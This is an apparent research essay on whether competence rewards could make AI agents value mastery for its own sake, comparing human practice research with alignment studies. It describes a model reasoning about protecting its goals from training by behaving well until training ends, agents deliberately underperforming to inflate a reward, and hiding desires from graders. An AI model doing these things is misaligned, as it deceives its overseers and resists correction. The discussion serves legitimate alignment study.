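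A wanton would have no reason to care which of its tendencies training strengthened. GLM-5.3's reasoning at least has the form of a second-order desire, because it is about which dispositions the model should have. An agent would also need this kind of reasoning to protect a love of practice from its developers, which is why Højmark and Newman worry about it. In their examples, the model seemed to think its developers wanted the goals it was protecting, but a model with bad goals could protect them the same way, by behaving well until training ended.

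The transcripts may reflect something shallower than a settled view GLM-5.3 holds of itself. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit came from reward-seeking during reinforcement learning, along with reasoning about the test rather than the task. If so, the model may be working out what a grader would like to read. OpenAI researchers who study models' awareness of being tested note that it has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. The behaviour was also occasional, so it is weak evidence of what GLM-5.3 would do if it had a standing opportunity to shape its own training.

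The published examples concern dispositions toward honesty, cheating and shutdown. Højmark and Newman do not report the model trying to preserve a liking for skill or a wish to improve, and their tests gave it no particular occasion to do so.

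## Culture and shared practices in human mastery

A pianist learns from other people to value playing well. Her teachers show her what a good performance sounds like, and composers have already written the chamber music she wants to play. A mastery drive may make a child enjoy getting better at things, but the child still needs something worth getting better at, a way to tell good work from bad, and people who keep her going when progress is slow. If these account for much of the time people spend on one skill, the drive accounts for less of it.

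### Standards of excellence

In *The Nature of the Virtues* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre defines a practice as a complex, cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence. By trying to meet those standards, people obtain goods they cannot get in any other way. Over time, they also extend what human beings can do and change their ideas of what is worth doing. Music, chess, football, farming and physics are practices. Tic-tac-toe, planting turnips and laying bricks are too simple to count, and so, presumably, is opening latches.

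MacIntyre imagines teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who doesn't particularly want to learn but badly wants sweets. The child gets 50 cents' worth of sweets for playing once a week and another 50 cents' worth for winning, against an adult who makes winning difficult but possible. As long as the sweets are the only reason to play, the child has every reason to cheat if nobody will notice. But the child may eventually come to play for the kind of analysis, imagination and competitive intensity that chess itself offers, and would then defeat only himself or herself by cheating.

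MacIntyre calls the sweets an external good, because there are always other ways to get them. For adults the external goods are usually money, status and prestige. The goods internal to chess are available only through chess or something very like it, and only people with experience of the game can recognise them.

As with Allport's musician, the first reward may only have introduced the child to something that satisfies an inborn liking for improvement. But that liking would not fully explain the child's new attitude. Someone who wanted only to improve would have a reason not to cheat in practice games, because cheating teaches nothing, but no reason to play fairly in a tournament, while someone who wanted only to succeed might cheat in both. The idea that winning by cheating is not really winning comes from chess players.

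The robot arm has nobody to learn standards of good work from. If it discovers that it can open a latch by bending the metal, its critic records a success and the failure rate falls. A locksmith would call the same result a botched job, because locksmiths share an idea of what opening a lock well involves. The engineer could add a penalty for damage, and later one for scratches, but each penalty would copy another part of the locksmiths' standard into the critic.

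Beginners have to accept a practice's standards before they can fully understand them. In MacIntyre's example, a listener who will not admit to being a poor judge of music will never learn to appreciate Bartók's last quartets. The standards also change. Two of the greatest violinists of Tchaikovsky's day refused to play his violin concerto because they thought it unplayable, but it is now part of the ordinary repertoire. This helps explain why the cellist is still working on the suite in her tenth year. Allport's theory applies only while her skill remains unfinished, and a practice can keep it unfinished by giving her better players to listen to.

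MacIntyre's argument is philosophical, and he does not estimate how many children stop caring about the sweets. He says only that we may hope they do. He also thinks practices cannot last without institutions, such as chess clubs and universities, which necessarily deal in money and status. Most real players therefore have both kinds of reason at once.

### Adopting a goal for the sake of the struggle

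In *Games and the art of agency*, C. Thi Nguyen, a philosopher at the University of Utah, argues that people can take on a goal temporarily because they want the experience of struggling for it. He calls this a motivational inversion in his book *Games* (2020). Ordinarily we choose means because we want an end, but this kind of player adopts the goal of winning in order to have the activity of pursuing it, and can drop that goal when the game is over.

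A man who plays chess every Sunday with his sister, an evenly matched opponent, might try hard to win but turn down lessons that would let him beat her every time. During play he looks like someone who wants to be good at chess, but he values the struggle of a close game, and becoming more competent would spoil it.

The philosopher Elisabeth Camp objects that disposable ends are common outside games. People take up knitting or kickboxing for their health or for company, and can give it up without much damage to who they are. Nguyen, in *Games Unlike Life*, replies that games are distinctive in how they control which reasons pass between the game and the rest of life. On either view, a person can pursue a skill with complete seriousness for an hour and have no lasting wish for it. Similarly, an artificial agent that tries intensely to improve whenever a task calls for improvement may have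 adopted that goal only for the task.

### When a score replaces the value

A goal can also spread beyond the setting it was made for. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a relative who went on a long European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits. She had looked forward to museums, operas and long dinners, but her friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not reached the day's target. Nguyen guesses that the friends never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

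Value capture occurs when a person whose values are rich and subtle, or becoming so, encounters a technology or an institution that offers a simpler version, usually a number, and "the simplified version takes over", according to an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026). Numbers have an advantage because they are easy to reason with and to justify to other people.

According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, nobody told Nguyen to care about the rankings of philosophy journals, but everyone around him talked in terms of rankings, and he came to assume that success in philosophy meant climbing them. He grew so bored with his own writing that he nearly left the profession. He recovered by ignoring the rankings and following his curiosity. By most measures of achievement, he was probably becoming more competent during the years he was bored.

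His story is evidence against treating human mastery as the pursuit of some quantity. A competence reward has to be a number, and an agent that came to want exactly what its critic scored would resemble John and Shelley more than the cellist, who cares about the sound of the suite and does not keep count. But John and Shelley had richer values for the number to displace, whereas an arm trained from random weights starts with no values.

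### What keeps people practising

The best-known research on long-term practice also gives enjoyment a limited role. In *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993) studied the Berlin violinists described in the previous section. They defined deliberate practice as activity designed specifically to improve performance, unlike play, which people do for enjoyment, and work, which they do for pay. Their theory holds that differences in performance depend largely on how much deliberate practice people have done. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, which criticizes the theory, calls it arguably the most influential in research on expertise. Ericsson and his colleagues also claimed that deliberate practice "is not inherently enjoyable" and that people do it because it makes them better.

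They compared three groups of ten students: those whom professors thought might become international soloists, other good violinists from the same department, and students training to be music teachers. The students rated 22 activities from 0 to 10 for how much each one helped their playing, how much effort it took and how enjoyable it was. For enjoyment, they had to disregard the result, as one might enjoy having a clean house but not the cleaning. Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the study with 39 violinists in Cleveland. The average enjoyment ratings were similar:

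| Activity | Berlin, 1993 | Cleveland, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Practising alone | 7.23 | 7.27 |
| Practice designed by a teacher | not asked | 6.49 |
| Playing alone for fun | 8.33 | 8.54 |
| Leisure | 8.93 | 9.08 |
| Household chores | 3.63 | 4.23 |
| Average of all activities | 6.52 | 7.02 |

The claim that practice is not enjoyable is too strong, since students in both cities rated it far above housework. They enjoyed playing for fun more, though it improved their skill less. These students had also kept going for at least ten years. Most children who hated practising had given up long before, so the ratings probably overstate how much learners in general enjoy it.

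The conflict between effective and enjoyable practice is sharper in spelling contests. In *Deliberate Practice Spells Success*, Duckworth, Kirby and colleagues (2011) followed children preparing for the US National Spelling Bee. Studying words alone predicted success better than being quizzed by others or reading for pleasure, but the children rated it the most effortful and least enjoyable of the three.

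Children rely heavily on parents and teachers to keep up the practice that mastery requires. Ericsson and colleagues draw on Benjamin Bloom's interviews with international-level performers in several fields. These performers had usually begun by playing around with the activity. After some months their parents noticed signs of promise, found a teacher, helped the child keep to a daily schedule, and pointed out the improvement that practice brought. Some families moved house to be near better facilities. Bloom found only one child in each family whom the parents regarded as special, which suggests how much of the family's time and money the process took.

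People also tend to stop practising when they lose their reason for it. Many elite adolescents who gave up competing stayed active in their field but almost stopped practising. A long-term study of artists found that some of the best could not earn a living from painting and had to take other jobs. They no longer had enough time to keep up their standard, and they gave up painting altogether because they could not accept doing it less well. Those artists cared about meeting a standard. A simple liking for improvement would not have made them quit, since a painter whose work has slipped has more room to improve.

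The theory's critics mostly dispute how much practice explains. Macnamara and Maitra did not tell their interviewers which group each student belonged to, or tell the students the study's purpose. By age 18, the best violinists had practised alone for about 8,200 hours on average, the good ones for about 9,800 and the less accomplished for about 4,600. The difference between the top two groups was not statistically significant, and in the original Berlin study the best group had practised more than the good one. Practice accounted for 26 per cent of the variation in skill, compared with 48 per cent in the original study. With 13 people in each group, neither figure is precise, but 26 per cent is close to the average across studies of music.

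*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 datasets covering 34,839 top adult performers, including Nobel laureates, Olympic champions, leading chess players and composers. Compared with people just below them, the very best had typically done less early practice in their own discipline and more practice in others, and had improved more slowly at first. Nearly 90 per cent of the world's top ten chess players under 14 and the later adult top ten were different people. Comparing only people near the top can exaggerate such a pattern, because anyone who got there with little practice must have had some other advantage. But Güllich and colleagues suggest that one explanation is that top performers searched for a discipline that suited them, and people can search only among the disciplines their society offers.

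### Why people say they learn

People in different cultures also give different reasons for learning. Jin Li, a psychologist at Brown University, asked college students in China and the United States what they associated with learning and how they would describe an ideal learner. In *Mind or Virtue*, Li reports that 79 per cent of the Chinese students but 15 per cent of the European Americans defined knowledge as a need to perfect oneself or as spiritual wealth. Facts, skills and an understanding of the world appeared in the definitions of 96 per cent of the European Americans and 32 per cent of the Chinese.

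Li concludes that the American students held a "mind" model of learning, in which a curious person explores, questions and enjoys the process. The Chinese students held a "virtue" model, in which the ideal learner has resolve, diligence, endurance of hardship, perseverance and concentration, and sees these as lasting character traits that apply to any subject. Such learners stay humble when they succeed so that they keep improving. When they fail, they feel shame, partly towards the people who raised them, and this gives them a reason to try harder.

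The difference already appears in preschool children, whom Li and a colleague asked to finish stories. One was about a bird that worked hard and learned to fly, and another was about a bear that gave up trying to catch fish. American children talked more about ability and clever strategies, and Chinese children more about diligence and persistence. After hearing about a child who came top of the class, Chinese children more often mentioned wanting to be like that child, while American children more often worried that classmates would reject them. The prestige of a skill can therefore motivate children in one culture to learn it but lose them friends in another.

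Statements about an ideal learner don't show what moves anyone to study, and China's educational ideas have come closer to Western ones since Li's early research. Larger studies of achievement give mixed results. *Passion matters but not equally everywhere* (2021) used data on about 1.2 million adolescent students in 59 societies. Interest, enjoyment and confidence predicted achievement everywhere, but much less strongly in collectivistic societies, where parents' support predicted it equally well. This fits Li's account, but *A passion for passion* found that university staff in China and Japan ranked passion higher as a criterion for choosing students than American staff did. Across 24 societies, teachers in the less individualistic ones also reported doing more to build students' interest and confidence. Those teachers may see passion as something a good teacher produces.

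Some of the motivation does look universal. *Adolescent well-being and learning in times of COVID-19* found that in every country it covered, including India, Finland, Poland and the United States, students who felt more competent also reported more intrinsic motivation to learn. The size of the association varied, and a survey cannot show whether the feeling of competence or the motivation came first. Still, we would expect this pattern if people everywhere like being competent and their cultures build different practices on that liking.

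### A drive that never appears alone

Let $M$ stand for decades of devotion to a skill, $D$ for the mastery drive and $C$ for a culture with practices, teachers and prestige. Everyone who has ever shown $M$ grew up with $C$, so the human record is evidence about

$$P(M \mid D, C).$$

Someone who expects a competence reward by itself to produce lasting devotion to competence needs to know about

$$P(M \mid D, \text{not } C),$$

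and no human life provides an example. The nearest cases are creatures that culture has hardly touched, such as infants and Harlow's monkeys. They explore and fiddle with things for hours, and then they turn to something else. If culture makes a large difference, the second probability could be low even though the first is respectable.

The mastery drive may still be necessary. A child who got no pleasure from improving might never reach the stage at which the standards of chess mean anything, however many sweets they were offered. Parents and teachers may succeed only because the child already has this drive. But the drive would then be one ingredient among several, and the inference from competence rewards covers only that one. This conclusion applies to lifelong mastery and doesn't affect the short-term evidence, since the people who chose games by their learning progress needed no tradition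 to guide them.

The argument also allows for an artificial agent that has the other ingredients. Developers already give some agents graded exercises, expert feedback and public rankings, which correspond loosely to lessons, teachers and prestige. An agent that combined these with a competence reward would resemble the cellist more closely than the robot arm does.

### Mastery values in human text

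Language models learn a good deal of human culture before they receive any reward. In pretraining, the first stage, developers adjust a model's weights so that it predicts the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text. To predict how a violin teacher's letter will continue, or a programmer's complaint about sloppy code, the model has to represent what such people admire and despise. Later training turns it into an assistant with a consistent character, or persona. A model could therefore speak and act like someone who loves a craft without ever receiving a competence reward.

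Experiments on other traits suggest that both stages can shape a model's conduct in this way. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text with varying amounts of discussion of how AI systems behave. The models behaved worse on tests when documents about badly behaved AI were added, while documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of bad behaviour from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. Similarly, the Claude models in the previous section behaved better after later-stage training on a constitution and stories about admirable AIs.

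Training a model on one narrow habit can also change its whole persona. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to some questions unrelated to code. The same code did not have this effect when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code for a security class. Researchers at OpenAI later found a pattern of activity inside such models that helped control the effect. In ordinary text, the pattern was most active in quotations from morally dubious characters. Training on insecure code had apparently strengthened a type of character that the model had already learned from its training text.

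None of these experiments measured a love of skill. But a model that learned a love of skill from human text could also learn attitudes that a reward for competence alone leaves out, such as seeing a win by cheating as worthless. Human text also describes cheats and reluctant pupils, so the model's behavior would depend on which kind of person its training and instructions lead it to imitate.

Mastery-like behaviour in a learned agent is hard to interpret because it can have several causes. Suppose a coding agent finishes a program, then spends an extra hour improving parts that no one will read, saying it wanted to get them right. Competence training may have given it a drive to improve, but it may equally be imitating conscientious programmers or have learned that graders like tidy code. The same doubt applies to developers' measurements of which tasks their models prefer.

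How much the behaviour $B$ should change anyone's mind depends on how much more likely it is if the agent has such a drive, $H$, than if it has not:

$$\frac{P(H \mid B)}{P(\text{not } H \mid B)} = \frac{P(B \mid H)}{P(B \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)}$$

An example with invented figures shows why less sophisticated systems can give clearer evidence. Suppose the coding agent would do the extra work 60 per cent of the time with the drive and 50 per cent without it, because so many of the programmers it learned from would do the same. Someone who began at even odds that the agent had the drive should move only to about 55 per cent after seeing it do the work. Suppose also that a robot arm, which began with random weights and has never processed text, would practise on spare latches 60 per cent of the time with the drive and 2 per cent without it. Seeing the arm practise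 should move the same person from even odds to about 97 per cent.

An obvious experiment is to give a competence reward to one of two copies of a pretrained model and then compare them. Both copies learned from the same text, so the text alone could not explain a difference. But the reward might work as the insecure code did, by bringing out a devoted craftsman persona that the model could already imitate. In that case, the rewarded copy should also change in ways the reward did not target, perhaps becoming more respectful of teachers or more contemptuous of shortcuts. Li's findings suggest another check. If a model's answers about why learning matters emphasize curiosity in English and self-perfection in Chinese, they probably come from what people have written in each language.

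If the habit of tidying for an extra hour came from human text, a developer could not remove it by leaving out the competence reward.

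## Conditions for a competence reward to become an intrinsic goal

A model can pick up a love of skill from its training text, but this doesn't show whether a competence reward could produce one. Six conditions are relevant to that question.

1. Training rewards competence, or competence reliably precedes reward, across many varied tasks.
2. The agent represents its own competence, or its improvement, as something it can aim at.
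3. Learning strengthens that aim directly, instead of a habit or a calculation that the agent makes afresh each time.
4. Later training does not remove the aim.
5. The aim extends beyond one episode, through memory, continued learning or long tasks.
6. The agent's own reasoning does not discard the aim.

Imagine two coding agents, both language models. The bonus agent spends part of each training episode on problems it sets itself. It might decide to learn an unfamiliar file format, try ten exercises, practise and take notes, and then try ten new exercises. With $C_{\text{start}}$ and $C_{\text{end}}$ for its success rates before and after practice, and $R_{\text{job}}$ for the reward from an ordinary coding job in the same episode, its total reward is

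$$R = R_{\text{job}} + 0.5\,(C_{\text{end}} - C_{\text{start}}).$$

Improving from three right answers in ten to seven adds 0.2. The weights stay fixed during an episode, so the improvement must come from the notes and anything else in the context window.

The curriculum agent receives only $R_{\text{job}}$, with no reward for learning progress. A separate program tracks the agent's progress on each kind of job and gives it more of the jobs where its success rate is changing fastest.

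### Reward across varied tasks

Skill brings people food, praise and status in nearly everything they do, and a built-in reward for improving would apply to any skill they took up. Developers could create similar conditions for an agent trained with a competence bonus by having it set itself problems in many fields.

The theory behind this condition comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019), which distinguishes the purpose for which someone shaped a system from the goal, if any, that the system pursues. A bottle cap keeps water in because a designer shaped it to, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. A trained network may be like the bottle cap, or it may search through possible plans for those that score well by some standard of its own. The paper calls the standard that developers write for training the base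 objective. It calls the network's own standard the mesa-objective, which is whatever standard the training process happened to find that performed well.

In one example, an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent whose goal is to reach doors and one whose goal is to reach red things earn the same reward in training, but their rewards can differ in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. Reaching red things is a proxy goal, meaning one that matches the rewarded goal in training but not elsewhere.

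Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann applied this kind of reasoning to large networks in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). They argued that networks trained by reinforcement learning could come to represent goals that carry over to new situations, and that these goals might merely have correlated with reward in training. Competence is a natural candidate because it precedes reward in so many tasks. But their argument was qualitative, so nobody could use it to estimate how fast such a goal would spread.

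Researchers have since begun to put numbers on the process. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It describes quantitatively the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common. Working separately at Cambridge, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived an exact rule for how the average level $T$ of a trait changes in one update. It turned out to be the Price equation, which biologists use for natural selection:

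$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

Here $s$ is the level of the trait in one attempt, and $\omega$ is the factor by which the update multiplies that attempt's probability. The first term is positive when updates favour attempts that show the trait. The second covers changes in the trait level of one and the same attempt, so it is zero for anything an observer can read off the output. For a trait that is either present or absent, the first term becomes

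$$\Delta T = p(1-p)(\omega_1 - \omega_0),$$

where $p$ is the share of attempts with the trait, and $\omega_1$ and $\omega_0$ are the average factors for attempts with and without it.

Suppose the bonus agent practises in 20 per cent of its attempts, and an update multiplies the probability of those attempts by 1.2 and of the others by 0.95. Practice then rises by 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.25, or four percentage points, to 24 per cent. This can happen even if the reward does not mention practice. But if the agent never practised, $p$ would be zero, and no reward could make practice more common. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) supports the role of both factors, as it predicted changes in a model's behaviour during reinforcement learning more accurately by combining how common each behaviour was beforehand with its advantage under the reward.

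Soubki and colleagues also trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that each came with somebody's suggested answer. The model earned reward only for correct answers, whatever the suggestion. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. It had learned to follow suggestions because doing so often preceded reward, although the reward never targeted that behavior. The experiment does not show whether the model had acquired a goal or only a habit.

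Training on varied tasks can favor a general aim over a narrow habit, because every kind of task can strengthen the aim, while the habit gains mostly from its own kind. In a simplified version of the toy model in *Physics of RL*, training on one kind of task strengthens both by one unit on that kind. On each other kind, it strengthens the aim by a tenth of a unit and the habit by a hundredth. With only one kind of task, both are strengthened equally. With 101 kinds, the aim receives 1 + 100 × 0.1 = 11 units on each kind, and the habit receives 1 + 100 × 0.01 = 2. If developers keep the total amount of training fixed, both figures fall by a factor of 101, but the aim is still strengthened 5.5 times as much as the habit.

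In the toy model's simulations, an aim that starts out rare can still become dominant if training is varied enough. A commenter objected that the model leaves out the downsides of pursuing a general aim, which might outweigh its benefits if the aim depends on local skill anyway. Apollo Research's framework similarly predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

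A competence goal benefits in the same way only if the tasks vary while the basis for reward stays the same. When the bonus agent sets itself problems in tax law, music software and chemistry and always gets the same bonus, wanting to improve leads to reward in all of them. If developers instead rewarded speed in some episodes and brevity or a user's approval in others, wanting to improve would lead to reward only some of the time, while wanting reward would always do so.

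An agent that receives a competence bonus only in one recognisable setting might also come to care about improving only in that setting. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* mentions a model that exploited flaws in its reward when coding but behaved well in chat. Similarly, the agent might care about improving only when a prompt invites it to set itself a problem.

### An idea of its own competence

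Music students hear their wrong notes, and their teachers point out the ones they miss. They don't need an accurate conscious estimate of their progress. In the curiosity experiments, players chose tasks partly by how fast they were improving, although other players' reports of their own improvement did not predict those players' choices.

A language model can meet this condition more easily than the robot arm. It learned the idea of getting better from text, and the bonus agent can compare its early exercises with its later ones. Training also rewards using that comparison. Suppose the agent can choose among three topics, and a day's practice would raise its success rate by 0 on one it has mastered, 0.4 on one within reach and 0.05 on one that is far too hard. Choosing at random earns an average bonus of 0.075, while choosing the topic where it can improve most earns 0.2.

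The agent may still represent something other than skill. Throughout training, more skill has meant more passed exercises, so an agent that wanted passes would behave like one that wanted skill until it reached a project with no tests. On that project, the agent that wanted skill might still practise, while the one that wanted passes might write itself easy tests. An agent that could not remember its earlier attempts, or misjudged them badly, would have no usable idea of improvement to aim at.

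### An aim rather than a habit or a calculation

The bonus agent's practice could have several causes. The agent might habitually write ten exercises whenever it meets a new file format. It might want the reward, or a finished program, and work out each time that practising would help. Or it might want improvement itself. Competence would be an intrinsic goal only in the last case. In people, a built-in pleasure in improving would strengthen that aim from the start, and Allport thought that people who began practising for other reasons could also come to value it for its own sake.

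We cannot use the Price equation to tell which cause prevails if all three lead to the same attempts with the same probabilities, because an update would then favour them equally. A change from calculating that competence is useful to wanting it for its own sake would appear in the equation's second term, since the agent would write the same words as before for a different reason. Soubki and colleagues find that term hard to interpret for inner traits. In their experiment on such traits, they kept the term at zero by measuring the trait in a layer of the network that training left unchanged. Their results are therefore weak evidence about how a means becomes an end.

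Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that needs no unnecessary instrumental reasoning. The same consideration gives some support to a competence goal on self-set problems, because an agent that simply wants to improve doesn't need to reason that practice leads to a bonus. Disuse might also favour a competence goal. If practice were always rewarded, a bonus-seeking agent's check on whether practice was worthwhile would never change its behaviour, and training might leave only the drive to practise.

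If practice were worthwhile only sometimes, however, it would be useful to check first. An agent that calculated whether to practise would do so before a long job but not before a short one, and would get more reward than an agent that always practised. Varied training can therefore help to spread a general interest in skill, but it can also favour agents that calculate the value of practice over agents that want skill for its own sake.

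The bonus agent's goal could also be the reward itself. If the agent deliberately failed all of its first ten exercises and then got seven out of ten right in the second set, it would earn 0.35, instead of the 0.2 it would earn by honestly starting at three. This would benefit an agent that wanted reward but not one that wanted skill. Having a separate program write exercises of equal difficulty would stop the agent from making the second set easier, but not from deliberately failing the first.

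Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which graders favoured one coding style and another authority, such as the user, favoured the opposite style. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The difference in how often the two copies used a given style showed whose preference they followed. In a run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. The test does not distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for some further purpose.

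The trend may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

The same design could help detect a competence goal. Researchers could teach one copy of the bonus agent that solving exercises by hand improves its skill but that graders prefer solutions copied from a library, and teach a second copy the reverse. If both copies chose the method they believed would improve their skill over the one they believed graders preferred, a desire for reward would be a poor explanation. They might still want skill as a means to helping users, so the test would also have to make them choose between skill and usefulness.

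### Surviving later training

Unlike a person learning the cello, a language model goes through later stages of training meant to change what it wants, and these can alter what earlier stages established. The *Beam Model Technical Report* finds that a model's state before reinforcement learning helps to predict its alignment-relevant behaviours afterwards, but that how common those behaviours are can change dramatically.

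According to the Price equation, practice would remain as common as before if later training did not affect its relative probability. A penalty on computing time could make it rarer. Suppose the bonus agent practises half the time when this later training begins, and each update multiplies its odds of practising by 0.9. After 20 updates, it would practise about 11 per cent of the time.

The desire to improve might fade more slowly than the practice, or not at all. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehaviour may change only what a model believes its grader rewards, not its preferences. A bonus agent that learned "graders dislike practice" could stop practising in training and resume where it thought nobody was grading. An agent that reasoned about its own future training, as GLM-5.3 occasionally did, would be better able to protect the desire by hiding it.

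Developers can also remove unwanted motives by testing a model before release and retraining it if they dislike the result. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that such testing often favours different motives from those that earn the most reward. A coding agent that ran up large bills by practising overnight would probably fail the tests, but one that practised only when computing was free, or when practice had some plausible use, could pass.

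### Scope beyond an episode

A person remembers yesterday's practice and expects to play tomorrow, so a wish to improve can easily become a project lasting years. The bonus agent is rewarded only for improvement within an episode. If it spent the last hour of an episode practising for future jobs, it would get less reward than if it finished the current one. Training would therefore discourage it from acting on a longer-term aim whenever doing so reduced its reward.

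Training may not remove an aim that extends beyond the episode if that aim doesn't reduce reward. If developers delete the agent's notes after every episode, "get better before this episode ends" and "get better" lead to the same behaviour. The behaviour would differ after release if a customer let the agent keep its notes for a year. An agent that aimed to improve only within each episode would start afresh on each job, perhaps practising the same exercises every time, while one that aimed to keep improving would build on what it had learned and might ask for projects that stretched it. Ngo and his co-authors called goals with this wider reach "broadly scoped" and worried that they give an agent instrumental reasons to seek power.

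Current models can at least think beyond the episode. Højmark and Newman saw GLM-5.3 do this, though it was considering its conduct, not its skills. Developers who wanted to keep an agent's competence goal short-term could limit what the agent carries from one job to the next. Letting it keep learning from its own work while still receiving the bonus would make the goal longer-term.

### The agent's own reasoning

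An agent that can examine a drive may replace it with a calculation of when practice is worthwhile, unless it values the drive itself. An amateur cellist keeps her love of practice partly because she approves of it, while a compulsive player keeps a drive he doesn't approve of because he can't remove it.

Today's models cannot rewrite their weights at will either, but their reasoning can override a motive in a particular case. If the bonus agent were asked for a new feature by noon, it might conclude that exercises would make it late and skip them. If every job had a deadline, its wish to improve might have no visible effect until someone gave it free time. To remove the wish entirely, the agent would need another goal that the wish obstructed and a way to change itself, such as influence over its own training data.

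Competence may escape this scrutiny more easily than most unintended goals because skill is useful for so many things. An agent that wanted red objects would struggle to explain to itself why a programming job required them, but one that wanted to improve could nearly always find a sensible reason to practise. It might therefore never have to decide whether it would still want the skill if the skill had no use.

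### The curriculum agent

Progress-based scheduling can make an agent learn faster even if the agent has no interest in progress. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives the speed at which average reward $R$ rises during training as

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \kappa\eta\,\sigma_R,$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant for the training method and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the reward among attempts at the same task. After its developers fitted the constant on a single run, the equation's predictions correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains in reward across 318 runs. For a job that an agent either passes or fails, $\sigma_R$ is 0.5 when it succeeds half the time and about 0.22 when it succeeds 5 or 95 per cent of the time. By this rule, the curriculum program more than doubles the speed of learning when it moves the agent from a nearly hopeless job, or a nearly perfect one, to one where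 success is about even.

The preference for progress belongs to the program, even though the program and the agent together resemble a curious child in moving from what they have mastered to what they can learn. The agent's weights change only in response to passed or failed jobs, and it need not even receive the progress figures. When developers release the agent without the program, it takes whatever jobs arrive.

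The curriculum agent could still acquire a competence goal by the other route. On a long job, it might learn that practising on a small example first leads to more passed tests, and then come to want the improvement for its own sake. The bonus agent could do the same, so comparing the two would show what the bonus adds. Developers could give each agent a day with no job, no bonus and no sign of a grader. If both spent it on exercises, the cause would probably be their shared training text or ordinary coding rewards. If the bonus agent practised more, that would suggest the bonus was the cause, but the agent might have learned only a habit of doing exercises, not a goal of improving. To distinguish the two, developers could offer a quicker way to improve that looked nothing like the training exercises and see whether the agent took it.

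### What is necessary and what is dispensable

An agent can want improvement for its own sake only if something in it represents improvement and learning has strengthened more than habits or calculations. The representation can be crude, and the agent need not be able to put it into words.

A competence reward can make improvement an intrinsic goal only if it also favours attempts in which the aim of improving influenced the agent's behaviour. Varied training is not strictly required, since an agent trained only on chess could come to want to get better at chess, as some people do. But rewarding competence across many fields makes a general wish to improve more likely.

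The goal must survive later training for the released agent to have it, but it could have existed earlier in training without surviving. It doesn't have to be long-term. An agent could want to improve by the end of the day, for the sake of improving, and not care about tomorrow. Memory and long tasks make such a goal more like the cellist's, and more harmful if it conflicts with what developers want. The condition on the agent's reasoning matters only once the agent can do something about its desires, so an agent that never reflects on itself meets it by default.

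Pleasure and boredom are part of human mastery but seem dispensable in a learned agent. Pleasure reinforces whatever led to improvement and makes people want to continue. A weight update can do the reinforcing without any feeling. To keep going during a task, the agent needs some internal activity that favours improvement when it chooses what to do, but the theory doesn't require that activity to be felt. Boredom moves people away from what they have mastered. An agent that wanted progress would leave a mastered task even without boredom, because it could make no more progress there, while one that wanted to perform well could stay without being bored.

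The agent does not need a body either, as long as it can observe the results of its actions, such as whether a program it wrote passes its tests. But a body does limit practice. The cellist's hands tire and she has to sleep, while an agent with the same wish to improve would stop only when it judged that it should, its computing budget ran out, or its developers stopped it.

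## Evidence from trained systems and how to read it

An agent that practises may want to be competent, or it may want something else that competence helps it get. Both motives produce the same behaviour as long as skill helps the agent reach that other goal, so an experimenter has to find situations in which the two motives lead to different choices.

### Wanting skill and using it

Suppose a coding agent studies an unfamiliar file format before each job that uses it, and its customer then switches permanently to another format. An agent that only wanted to finish jobs would have no reason to keep studying the old format, but one that wanted to be good at using it might continue in its spare time.

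An agent that practises in a free afternoon gives up no reward, though, so its persistence doesn't show how much it wants the skill. The experimenter can measure this by making the agent give up reward to practise. For example, the agent might choose between a job that earns a reward of 1 and a hurried version that earns 0.8 but leaves an hour for practice. The experimenter can then lower the reward for the hurried version until the agent stops choosing it. The most reward the agent will give up is a measure of how strongly it wants to improve. The agent must also believe that the extra skill will never make up for the lost reward, because otherwise it could be practising just to earn more reward later.

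The experimenter can also move the agent to a subject its training never covered. If an agent rewarded for improving at programming has acquired competence in general as a goal, it should also try to improve at chess endings or Latin verse. If it practises only on exercises like those in its training, it has probably learned something narrower.

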